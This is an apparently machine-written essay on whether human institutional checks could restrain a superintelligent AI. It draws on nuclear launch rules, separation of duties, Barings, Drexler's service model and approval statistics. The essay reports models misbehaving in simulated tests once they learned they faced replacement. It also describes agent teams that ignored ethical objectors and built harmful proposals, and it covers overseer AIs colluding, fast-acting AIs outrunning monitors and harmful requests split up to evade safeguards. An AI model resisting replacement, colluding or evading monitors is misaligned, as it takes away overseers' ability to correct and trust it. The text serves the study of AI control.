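# Institutional Checks on Powerful Agents and Whether They Can Constrain a Superintelligent System

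## What the checks are and what a superintelligent system changes

Institutional checks are the arrangements an organisation uses to protect itself from people who hold power inside it. For example, a company requires two signatures on a large cheque, and a constitution lets a court overrule a minister. People designed these checks to restrain other people. Researchers now disagree about whether the same checks could restrain an AI system much more capable than its overseers. An overseer here is any person, body or AI system whose job is to check an agent. The answer depends on why a check works when it does. The crews who launch American nuclear missiles are a good first case because the Air Force has published very detailed requirements for them.

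### The two-person rule

The Minuteman is a nuclear missile kept in an underground silo. Two officers in a buried control centre launch it if the President orders them to, and they keep the launch keys in a small red safe. The safe has two locks, and both officers must open it, according to a caption in Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life*. The locks belong to the crew on duty. Wilderman, a retired missile officer, describes a typical shift in *Behind Blast Doors*, where the locks came off at each changeover and the officers inventoried the keys and documents. To launch, each officer takes one key and they turn them in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both, and the launch needs a further "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

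This is the two-person rule, and it combines several checks. The keys are an example of separation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no single actor can complete it alone. The order itself is subject to layered approval, which means that a decision must pass several reviewers or stages before it takes effect. Both officers must authenticate the order, and then a second crew must agree. An Air Force code controller told Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, that the second crew is there to stop one control centre from "going rogue".

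Monitoring means observing an agent's actions or internal condition to detect or deter misconduct. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires that at least two control centres normally watch each silo and be able to block a launch from it. A single launch vote is subject to a timer of at least 30 minutes, so that the other crews have time to notice and inhibit it. The safeguard therefore seems to depend on somebody acting before the timer runs out. One of the two officers on shift may sleep, but both must be awake whenever the container of authentication codes is open. Wiese reports that the Air Force also screens the officers for mental, physical and personal fitness through its Personnel Reliability Program.

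The last of the four checks, opposed interests, is an arrangement in which one actor gains by exposing or blocking another's misconduct. Missile crews have only a weak version of it. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear safety instruction, *AFI91-101* (2020), requires each member of a pair to stop an unauthorised act and report it at once, and makes failure to do so an offence under military law. Crew members can therefore be punished for staying silent, but these provisions do not reward them for catching a partner.

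These checks restrain the crews on behalf of the President, who alone can authorise a launch. They do not restrain the President. They must also keep the missiles usable, so several control centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

### Principals and agents

In economists' general description of the crew's position, a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other aims. Arrow, in *The Economics of Agency* (1984), distinguished two ways this goes wrong. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does and cannot infer it from the result, because luck also affects the result. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but lacks the knowledge to judge whether it was the right one. Neither problem would matter much if the principal and agent wanted the same thing.

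*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a small example of the standard remedy. A miner can work hard or shirk, and the mine's owner cannot see which. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a flat wage the miner shirks, because extra effort brings no extra pay, so the owner does best to pay the minimum, here zero, and expects $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, the miner has just enough reason to work hard. Expected output rises to $1,500, and the owner keeps about $1,433 after an expected bonus of about $67.

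The bonus does not require the owner to watch the miner or make digging more pleasant. But it depends heavily on the owner knowing that the miner has exactly two choices, how each one changes the odds, and that a good find will become known. If the miner can also carry gold out through a tunnel the owner does not know about, the bonus solves very little.

Arrow's example of a better-informed agent was the doctor. Patients go to doctors because doctors know more, but this also means patients cannot tell whether a doctor has been diligent. Under agency theory, we would expect fees to depend on how the patient fares. Arrow observed that they don't, and that the profession relies in good measure on ethics absorbed during training, backed by reputation and some formal punishment. So in a familiar case where the agent knows far more than the principal, society relies quite a lot on the agent's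 character.

Rauba and colleagues argue that the model fits AI systems, at least where a supervising agent hands out subtasks to other agents and combines their answers. The supervisor does not see everything a sub-agent has read. Researchers struggle to tell from a large network's parameters what it is computing, and an agent may compose its explanation for a decision afterwards. As evidence of differing aims, the paper cites simulated tests in which models from several developers misbehaved after learning that they faced replacement.

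### Madison's argument

Madison made the classic case for checks that do not rely on good character in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which defended the proposed American constitution. He thought that external safeguards had proved inadequate to keep the branches of government apart, and that the officials in each branch also needed the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he described the general policy as supplying "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives".

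Madison set conditions for rivalry between branches to work. The members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Each branch's means of defence had to match the danger of attack. He admitted that the branches could not be equally strong, since the legislature predominates in a republic, and he proposed splitting it into two houses elected in different ways. He also kept the voters as the primary control and called the rest "auxiliary precautions". His argument is much narrower than the claim that rivalry can restrain anyone, because it requires rivals strong enough to resist one another and a public outside them that keeps the final say.

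### Motives and options

An organisation can try to shape what an agent wants, by selecting it carefully or, with an AI system, by training it. It can also limit what the agent can do or stands to gain, without changing what it wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these motivation control and option control. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), he describes an AI system as going rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. That comparison depends partly on the system's motives, which include how much it wants the power it would get, how much it dislikes the means, and how averse it is to failure. It also depends on the options themselves, so an overseer can make the rogue plan less likely to succeed or make cooperation more rewarding, even if the system's motives stay the same.

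The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction earlier. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his two categories. "Capability control" covers confining a system, deliberately giving it poor hardware or data, setting automatic shutdown triggers, and making it depend on rewards that humans hand out. "Motivation selection" covers attempts to give it good aims. Bostrom's placement of rewards under capability control fits the miner, who dislikes digging as much after the bonus as before.

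The four institutional checks mostly control an agent's options rather than its motives. Separate keys remove an option outright, a second approval or a watching crew makes a bad plan more likely to fail, and opposed interests bring in someone who wants it to fail. Personnel screening is the exception. It selects for motives and character, and the missile force plainly regards it as indispensable. Human institutions rarely test option control by itself, because they apply it to people who have already been selected, most of whom have no wish to start a war.

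Option control is appealing for AI because it could provide safety without certainty about a system's motivations, but it requires the overseer to know the system's options. Carlsmith mainly worries that advanced systems may find strategies that humans could not have thought of, or could not recognise as dangerous while they unfold. He concludes that option control is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that a mature science of motivation control will probably also be necessary by the time anyone builds a superintelligent system. He still sees some value in option control for superintelligent systems, because making a rogue plan harder can change whether the plan looks worth trying.

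### The capability gap

A superintelligent system is an AI system, or a coordinated group of them, that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at most cognitive tasks. Bostrom's phrase, which Alfonseca and colleagues quote, is "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Including organisations sets a higher bar, which matters here because organisations carry out the checks. A program that outperforms any single engineer might still lose to an air force with thousands of staff and plenty of time to go through the logs.

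The capability gap is how far an agent's abilities exceed those of its overseers on the matters they oversee. One system can have many gaps. It might be far ahead of its overseers at writing software but barely ahead at telling whether a door is shut. Giving overseers better tools narrows the gap. Carlsmith points out that even when a system is vastly better than humans at hacking or persuasion, it still matters how it compares with defenders aided by weaker but still superhuman AI systems.

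Economic theory does not settle how much harm a wide gap does. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), argued that fears of catastrophe from more capable AI agents do not fit the large literature on agency failures. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch hiring people to run the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable agents. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched for models of that situation and consulted contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The vast majority of models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out the tunnel. They concluded that the literature offers little evidence for or against the more extreme AI scenarios. Hanson replied that the burden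 of argument lies with those who call the AI case radically different. That may be a fair default, but economists have still hardly modelled the case.

Arguments about these checks often conflate two situations. In one, humans, perhaps with weaker AI tools, check a single superior system. In the other, several superior systems check one another for human benefit, as in the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to divide work among many AI systems. An objection to one arrangement may not apply to the other. Human review is much less effective if no human can follow a system's reasoning, but a rival system might follow it easily. If superior systems can bargain among themselves, their rivalry gives humans little protection, but this objection doesn't apply to a lone system because it has no equal to bargain with.

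Human checks on a superintelligent system tend to end up relying on other AI systems. Carlsmith expects that blocking superhuman strategies will take superhuman help. He is fairly hopeful about building up that help from weaker AI systems that people have reason to trust. He calls it "extremely dicey" to rely on systems that might side with the one they oversee, because they could collude in ways that no human would spot.

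### Four assumptions about the agent

All the checks depend, to differing degrees, on four assumptions: that the agent cannot do the whole task alone, that overseers can recognise misconduct, that overseers will not side with the agent, and that the agent can be penalised. All four are unusually easy to see in the missile rules.

The Air Force aims its two-person concept at "a lone individual", in the words of its 2020 instruction. Placing the switches 12 feet apart works because one missile officer cannot reach both at once. Splitting a task in this way helps only if the agent in question cannot control all the parts or bypass them. An AI agent may be able to run as several copies, persuade the other keyholder, or find a way to get the same result without the switches.

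Each member of the pair must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" in the task at hand, and the Air Force holds escorts for unqualified visitors to a similar standard. A human and a superintelligent system would not be a valid pair for any task where the capability gap is wide, because the human would be more like the unqualified visitor. The human would also have to react quickly enough. Thirty minutes is a reasonable time for one crew to notice what another has done, but Carlsmith warns that an AI system could take all its harmful actions in a period too short for any overseer to respond.

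The two keys offer no protection if both officers agree to misuse them, so the Air Force adds the outside vote and the screening, and it bars two people with only interim certification from forming a pair. Officers can also agree to break a rule without plotting anything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the door open to more scrutiny* describes two crews, at bases in North Dakota and Montana, who deliberately left the blast door open while one officer slept, against the safety rules. In each crew, both officers apparently went along with the violation, though their job included checking each other.

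The Air Force punished both officers in each of those crews, which it could do because officers have careers and can go to prison. Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI risk, made this point central to his answer to Hanson. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), he listed child rulers whose guardians or ministers removed them, such as Edward V of England, and argued that agency losses look modest in economics because economists study settings where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour. A commenter objected that the list doesn't show how often child rulers fared worse than adult ones, but this doesn't undermine the point about enforcement. Carlier and Davidson say that most agency models assume contracts hold, which they find plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if powerful AI systems do the enforcing. Wages are a smaller obstacle than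 they seem, since computing power could stand in for money. But Carlier and Davidson doubt that a system the police and the military cannot constrain would keep a bargain for the sake of future dealings with humans, because it could copy itself to do the work or cooperate with other AI systems instead.

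## Dividing duties and information

Most organisations divide duties for something much duller than a missile launch, such as paying a bill.

### A payment in three steps

Suppose a purchasing clerk enters a request to pay a supplier £40,000 and attaches the invoice. The clerk cannot release the money. A manager compares the request with the original order and the delivery note, then authorises it or sends it back. The manager cannot enter requests or add new suppliers. Once the bank has paid, a bookkeeper who can neither request nor authorise payments reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank's statement line by line with the authorised requests.

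A clerk who invents a supplier has to get a forged invoice past the manager. A dishonest manager has nothing to authorise until a clerk sends a request. If money leaves without an authorised request, the bookkeeper finds an unmatched payment on the statement. By then the money may be gone, so reconciliation mostly limits how long a theft can go on. It also depends on the statement coming from the bank, because a document that the clerk or the manager could edit would be very weak evidence.

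The division fails if one person can both cause a loss and control the record that would reveal it. A clerk who can also authorise payments can submit a false request and approve it, and the bookkeeper will see records that match. A bookkeeper who can also release money can pay a friend and mark the payment as matched.

The division of duties depends more on who does what on each payment than on anyone's job title. In a small office, one person might request payments on Monday and authorise a colleague's on Tuesday, as long as nobody authorises their own. A computer can enforce this rule only if it can reliably tell the staff apart, which is difficult when they are copies of the same program.

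Companies usually divide information as well as duties. Compartmentalisation means giving each actor only the information and access it needs for its part of the task. A clerk, for example, can open a supplier's file but not the payroll. This limits what else a dishonest or careless clerk can damage, though it doesn't stop the clerk from forging an invoice.

### Least privilege and the Clark-Wilson model

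Computer scientists wrote both practices down as design principles in 1975. Under least privilege, every program and user has only the access that the job requires. Separation of privilege applies the missile crew's two-key rule to programs as well as people. The argument for least privilege concerned accidents at least as much as crime. A program that cannot access the payroll cannot corrupt it through a bug, and if someone does corrupt it, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

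The 1987 Clark-Wilson model turns these ideas into rules for a business computer system. It is designed mainly to keep records correct, whereas military security had concentrated on keeping them secret. Users can change a protected record, such as an account balance, only through permitted programs called transformation procedures. Each procedure must take the records from one valid state to another. A payment procedure, for example, would reduce the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount, or do nothing.

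The system then keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which records. The clerk has an entry for creating requests on supplier accounts but none for releasing payments. Other programs test whether the records are still valid, for instance by checking that the books balance. Every procedure must also log enough for somebody to reconstruct what happened. Whoever certifies a procedure and decides who may use it cannot run it, because otherwise a programmer could approve a back door and then use it.

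An AI agent fits this scheme fairly well as a user but badly as a procedure. Someone has to certify that a procedure handles every possible input safely, including a malicious invoice, and nobody can yet do that for a large language model. It therefore seems sensible to let the agent request actions and have an ordinary program carry them out. Even then, the rules do not cover whether a payment is wise. If a persuasive clerk convinces the manager that a worthless consultancy contract is worth £40,000, the payment breaks no rule.

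### Barings

Nick Leeson, an employee in Singapore, destroyed Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. He became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. He was authorised to do arbitrage, buying contracts on one exchange and selling them on another to profit from small price differences. His managers considered this low-risk because the two sides cancel out. Instead, Leeson secretly placed large one-sided bets on Japanese share and bond prices. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades, so he could falsify the records and record his losses in a hidden account.

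The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament (Hansard, 1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts them at £827 million by 27 February 1995, or £927 million including the cost of closing his positions. According to the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), the whole group had capital of about £350 million, and its draft accounts for 1994 had shown a pre-tax profit of £102 million.

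In 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act on the advice. The inquiry afterwards called clear segregation of duties fundamental to any effective control system. But a separate settlement clerk might not have been enough, since Leeson was general manager and could have been the clerk's boss. Separating the duties would have required someone who did not report to him.

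His overseers in London also had many reasons to be suspicious. According to Hansard, they sent money to Singapore without independently checking the requests or matching them to known trades. They thought they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. They did not question very high profits from trading that was supposedly almost riskless. By the end, funding for the Singapore office was twice the group's capital. About a quarter of the eventual losses came on a single day, which is faster than a monthly reconciliation could have tracked.

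The inquiry blamed people's failure to do their jobs rather than complicated finance, and found that nobody had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities during 1994. Barings is therefore strong evidence that combining these two roles is dangerous, but weaker evidence that separating them would have saved the bank. It provides little evidence about capability gaps, because Leeson did not have to be much cleverer than his overseers. He only needed to hold both roles and have overseers who never combined what each of them knew.

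### Drexler's four jobs

Drexler would build this sort of division into advanced AI from the start. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks and don't need a single general agent behind them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) splits a large undertaking into four jobs.

Suppose a city wants a flood barrier. Several AI systems compete to propose designs and criticise one another's. Humans choose a design, with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems and explain the options. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in small pieces, each with a budget and a schedule. Other systems monitor the work and report to humans, who can change the plan along the way. Drexler claims that such an arrangement could reach superintelligent levels of capability although neither the parts nor the whole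 would be "a superintelligent AI".

Drexler's scheme closely resembles the payment, with proposing corresponding to the request, choosing to the authorisation and overseeing to the reconciliation. The main benefit is that the plan has to exist outside the system that made it, so people can read it, give it to critics or reject it before anyone carries it out. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that both plans and acts, whose plans may be uninterpretable and in effect secret.

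The jobs, however, are not equally demanding. A system that can design something no human engineer could design needs a broad understanding of the world, so most of the danger may lie in the proposing systems. If these are too limited to be dangerous, they may also be too limited to solve the hardest problems. A proposing system can also cause harm without operating any machinery if people build what it designs. A harmful feature that no human can recognise would pass from proposal through selection to construction, even if every stage were carried out correctly.

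Drexler relies on the rival critics to catch this. That is reasonable if at least one critic can understand the design and would expose it. He argues that designers can make collusion fail by using diverse systems and limiting how they communicate. Although he talks of safety without trust, he is cautious about the scheme as a whole, and writes in the 2019 report that the options the scheme opens up "mitigate but do not solve" the control problems of general AI agents.

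### Nadella's insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument about company security. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argues that companies should treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders. The models need not be malicious to pose a risk, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already manage human insiders by verifying their identities, limiting their privileges, logging their actions and containing the damage they could cause.

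Nadella's summary was that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company might rent a model from a developer, but the company's own software should control which files the model can open and which actions it can take. Nadella would also separate the model from the harness, the program that organises the model's work and moves it from one step to the next. He traced this to an old security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. The Clark-Wilson model similarly prevents users from editing the list that sets their permissions.

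Two of Nadella's requirements apply directly to Barings. No model should verify its own work, and no single model should control "both a system's behavior and the evidence" that people need to judge it. Leeson controlled both. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model during a task, which reconciliation alone would not provide.

The essay is an engineering proposal and reports no tests. Nadella explicitly sets aside the problem of giving models good aims. He also applies "Super Intelligence" to systems that companies already use, a much lower bar than Bostrom's. His argument is quite convincing for models about as capable as a good employee. It is harder to say how far it extends beyond that, because the usual ways of containing insiders came from experience with human insiders.

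### Twelve tasks, alone and in teams

Dividing work among AI agents does not automatically make them behave better. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents on the same 12 tasks. The members of each team had different roles and a shared goal. The main results concern Claude Opus 4.1, and most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

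The researchers gave a simulated consultancy ten tasks, each modelled on conduct that had led a US federal agency to take action against a company or an individual. In one, a bank wants to make more money from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison with a single agent fairer, the researchers gave that agent the list of roles and asked it to simulate the discussion before writing.

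The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager split the work into tickets for coders, who also approved one another's code. In the first task, the team had to build a news recommender that maximized views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. In the second, it wrote a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

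The researchers scored the software by running it on new data and measuring, for example, how many sepsis cases it missed. For the consultancy, an AI grader scored each proposal's business value and, separately, its ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, so "ethics" here means roughly the standards the developer trained the model to follow.

On average, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In a shorter account of the study, Shen and colleagues report that in the loan task, one of the clearest cases, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding low-income postcodes and offering loans that would keep people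 refinancing. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a plan for documentation that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the consultancy proposals blind also found a large gap. Their average ethics score was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI grader. The crowdworkers were not ethicists, and their scores for individual proposals agreed only moderately with the grader's (a rank correlation of 0.57). Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only part of the gap. When Shen and colleagues removed refusals, the gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale.

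The transcripts suggest how this happened. When a manager agent split up a task, ethical limits tended to disappear unless it wrote them into the sub-tasks. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, mostly did their work without raising any. Single agents saw the whole problem and reasoned explicitly about ethics. In 30 of 50 runs of the news task, the single agent combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords. In 37 of 50 runs, the team used a model's predictions without explicit safeguards.

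Raising a concern often achieved nothing. Agents busy with their own sub-tasks ignored emails from objectors and then left the objectors out of later messages. They also stopped emailing agents who refused to take part, so a refusal was less likely to reach the final proposal. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict.

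Reading transcripts is a weak way to establish causes. The researchers also sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, varying the number of agents, the hierarchy and who could email whom, and these changes made little difference. If missing information were the main problem, more connections should have helped. Narrow job descriptions and the agents' readiness to go along with their colleagues may have mattered more than the limits on communication between them.

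The choice of model mattered much more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the newer model behaved better by the same amount alone and in teams, so the gap stayed at about 0.142. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's.

The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap in ethics scores between working alone and working in teams. GPT-4.1 scored low in both settings. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its results are a poor test of teamwork. Since neither model was trained on Claude's constitution, the researchers also graded the GPT proposals against OpenAI's published specification, and again found differences in only some scenarios.

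Replacing the model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings, while reorganising the agents barely changed it. For these tasks at least, what the agents were willing to do mattered more than how the researchers organised them. All five models date from 2025, and later ones may have closed the remaining gap.

However, the experiment did not test an arrangement like the payment system. In the consultancy, an agent could object to a decision but not veto it, and its colleagues could stop writing to it. In the payment system, a clerk cannot bypass the manager, because the bank will not pay without the manager's authorisation. The software team did require approval from a colleague, but nobody had made that colleague responsible for ethics. The experiment therefore suggests that dividing labour to get more done does not provide the safety benefits of dividing authority.

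### Coordinators, copies and missing context

Someone has to split up a task and combine the results. In many AI systems, a supervising agent does both and decides what to show to humans, so it sees the whole task even if no other agent does. Shen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts helped an adversary get past models' safeguards. A supervising agent with bad aims could do the same to the agents it supervises.

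Separation of duties and compartmentalisation conflict when agents are expected to refuse to take part in misconduct. A missile officer can refuse to turn a key because the officer knows what the key does, but an agent told only to calculate a pressure or book a lorry has no reason to refuse. Withholding context limits the harm an agent can do by itself, but it also makes the agent easier for somebody else to misuse. A designer who wants agents to check one another has to tell them enough to recognise misconduct and ensure that the coordinator cannot bypass their refusals.

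One way to weaken the coordinator is to make it an ordinary program with fixed steps, which is roughly what Nadella wants from the harness. That suits payments, where everybody knows the steps in advance, much better than research or open-ended engineering, where deciding on the next step is a large part of the work.

Dividing information can also keep overseers from noticing a problem. At Barings, the London office saw the money going out and the internal auditors saw that one man held two jobs, but nobody matched the funding requests to the trades. An overseer with access to everything could have done that. In a large AI operation, however, there would be so much material to review that this overseer would probably be another AI system, and the company would have created an insider with more access to information than any other. Nadella warns in his essay that using models to watch models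 can leave a company with "nested black boxes".

A partial answer is to give an overseeing system wide access to read and no access to act, much as a bookkeeper can see every payment but cannot make one. The system could still do harm, since humans would act on its reports, and a very persuasive system could get them to do what it wanted. But to go undetected, a false report would at least have to match records that the overseer could not change.

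Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and perhaps the same aims, even when a company gives them separate accounts and instructions. If the requesting, authorising and reconciling agents all run on one model, the company's software will still register three users. The Clark-Wilson rules depend on telling users apart, but account names do not show which agents run on the same model. Nadella asks for diversity among models partly for this reason.

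Copies of a model do not always behave alike. In the teams of Opus 4.1 agents, some agents objected to a plan while others ignored them, evidently because they had different instructions. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary errors, but it is poor evidence about a model with hidden aims, because giving copies different jobs need not change an aim they all share.

AI removes one traditional excuse for combining roles. A small office may not have three people to handle its payments, but an extra agent costs little. The larger drawback of dividing roles is now the withholding of context. Least privilege assumes that somebody can say in advance what a job requires, which is easy when the job is entering invoices. But an agent investigating why payments keep failing might need the bank's messages, the supplier's emails or the software's source code, and nobody will know which until it has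 started looking. If its overseers refuse its requests for access, it may fail or give bad advice, but if they approve every request, the limits will soon restrict very little.

Temporary access is a reasonable compromise, with each extension needing approval and expiring when the task ends. It works as long as the approver can tell necessary requests from merely plausible ones, which is difficult when the system is far more capable than the approver. A superintelligent system might also infer much of the withheld information from the part it receives, so withholding the rest would make it less useful without keeping it ignorant. Restricting what such a system can do is more reliable than restricting what it knows. Even if it deduces the supplier's account number, it cannot move the £40,000 when the bank requires a second credential, unless it can steal that credential, break the bank's software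 or persuade the manager to approve the payment.

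## Approval in several stages

A company that worries about one manager approving a bad payment can send the request to a second manager, and then to a third. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) give a simple model of how much this helps. People sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones, and the model describes how an organisation's structure combines these errors. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve projects alone, so a project that one person rejects can still go ahead if another approves it.

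### Three reviewers

Suppose each reviewer passes a good proposal with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the next reviewer more likely to make the same one. A hierarchy of *n* reviewers, all of whom must approve, then passes good proposals with probability 0.9ⁿ and bad ones with probability 0.2ⁿ. With three reviewers, these probabilities are 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so the company loses about a quarter of its good proposals and lets through fewer than one in a hundred of its bad ones.

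The same three people could vote instead. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the model to committees, whose costs include the hours members spend on each decision. With the same reviewers, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| All three must approve | 73% | 0.8% |
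| Two of the three must approve | 97% | 10% |
| Any one of the three can approve | 99.9% | 49% |

A majority vote of three reviewers approves more good proposals and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer does. Requiring all three approvals makes sense only when bad proposals do much more harm than good ones do good. Out of 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are good, adding a third reviewer to a hierarchy of two blocks about 73 more good proposals and only about 3 more bad ones. The third reviewer is therefore worth having if a bad proposal does at least 23 times as much harm as a good one does good, and a fourth is worth having if it does about 100 times as much. Missile launches easily meet both thresholds, but stationery orders do not.

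The results depend heavily on how well reviewers can tell good proposals from bad. If a very capable agent can make its bad proposals look almost as good as its good ones, each reviewer might pass 90% of the good and 85% of the bad. Three reviewers in sequence would then pass 73% of the good and 61% of the bad, so the extra reviewers would mostly reduce how much work gets done.

An agent can also get a bad proposal approved by repeatedly revising and resubmitting it. Each version has a 0.8% chance of passing three reviewers, but if the agent submits 100 versions and the reviewers judge each one afresh, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. Reviewers need to keep a record of what they have refused, especially when the agent can write a new version in seconds.

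### Shared blind spots

Independence matters at least as much. Suppose three layers of review each miss 10% of dangerous proposals. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of dangerous proposals get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, such as a faulty safety manual that all three reviewers rely on. All three layers then fail together in 2% of cases (a fifth of 10%). The remaining 8% of misses are still independent, so they coincide about 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0005 of the time. The total failure rate is 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205, or about 2%, some twenty times higher than before.

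This is common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Even a fairly small shared risk of failure accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Adding a fourth layer would reduce the total from 2.05% to just over 2%, and even a hundred layers could not bring it below 2%. Correcting half of the errors in the manual would roughly halve the total.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

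These figures assume that dangerous proposals arrive at random. An agent that wanted to get a dangerous proposal approved would look for one of the 2% that every layer misses, and if it found one, three approvals would give no protection. Protection against such an agent depends mainly on how hard those cases are to find, and the average failure rate is a poor guide to that.

### Four eyes

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend that at least two people handle each piece of business, which they call the four-eyes principle. Schickora, in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it in a standard corruption game, in which one player can bribe another who acts as an official. Introducing the principle increased corrupt behaviour. Team members could discuss decisions through messages, which the experiment recorded, whereas the reviewers in the economic model act independently.

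Other experiments have given mixed results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when participants played the game once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, a student paper by Horten, lists one further experiment, by Frank and colleagues in 2015, which also found more corruption under the four eyes principle. Three laboratory games are limited evidence about real companies, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a second signature always helps.

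A different experiment suggests why it might not. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had 20 pairs in Germany roll dice in private for 20 rounds. In each round, the first player rolled and typed in a number. The second player saw that number, then rolled and typed in a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

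Honest pairs would match on one roll in six, or about 3.3 times in 20. These pairs reported 16.3 matches on average. People who played both roles alone also cheated, but less, reporting 11 matches on average. Half of the second players reported a match every time. Five first players reported a six on every roll, and all five of their partners always reported a match, compared with five of the other 15 second players.

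Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player €1 per round whether or not the numbers matched. Matches fell to 8.3 out of 20, and the cost of each round fell from €8.56 to €2.80. Some second players evidently still lied to benefit their partners. Each version involved only 20 pairs, but a repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results.

Nobody had asked the second player to check anything, and nobody could catch them lying, so they were not an approver in the usual sense. But an honest second player would have stopped most of the false payments, and many chose not to stop them when they shared the proceeds. An organisation should therefore avoid paying approvers according to how much they approve. The same caution seems reasonable for AI reviewers. If a developer trains a reviewer and a proposer together and rewards both whenever they finish a task, the reviewer has an incentive to approve.

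### More guards

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards around nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding security forces could increase the risks they are there to reduce.

Sagan's first reason was common-cause failure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains it with his comparison to aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first stops, but every extra engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. This is a serious possibility, since the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

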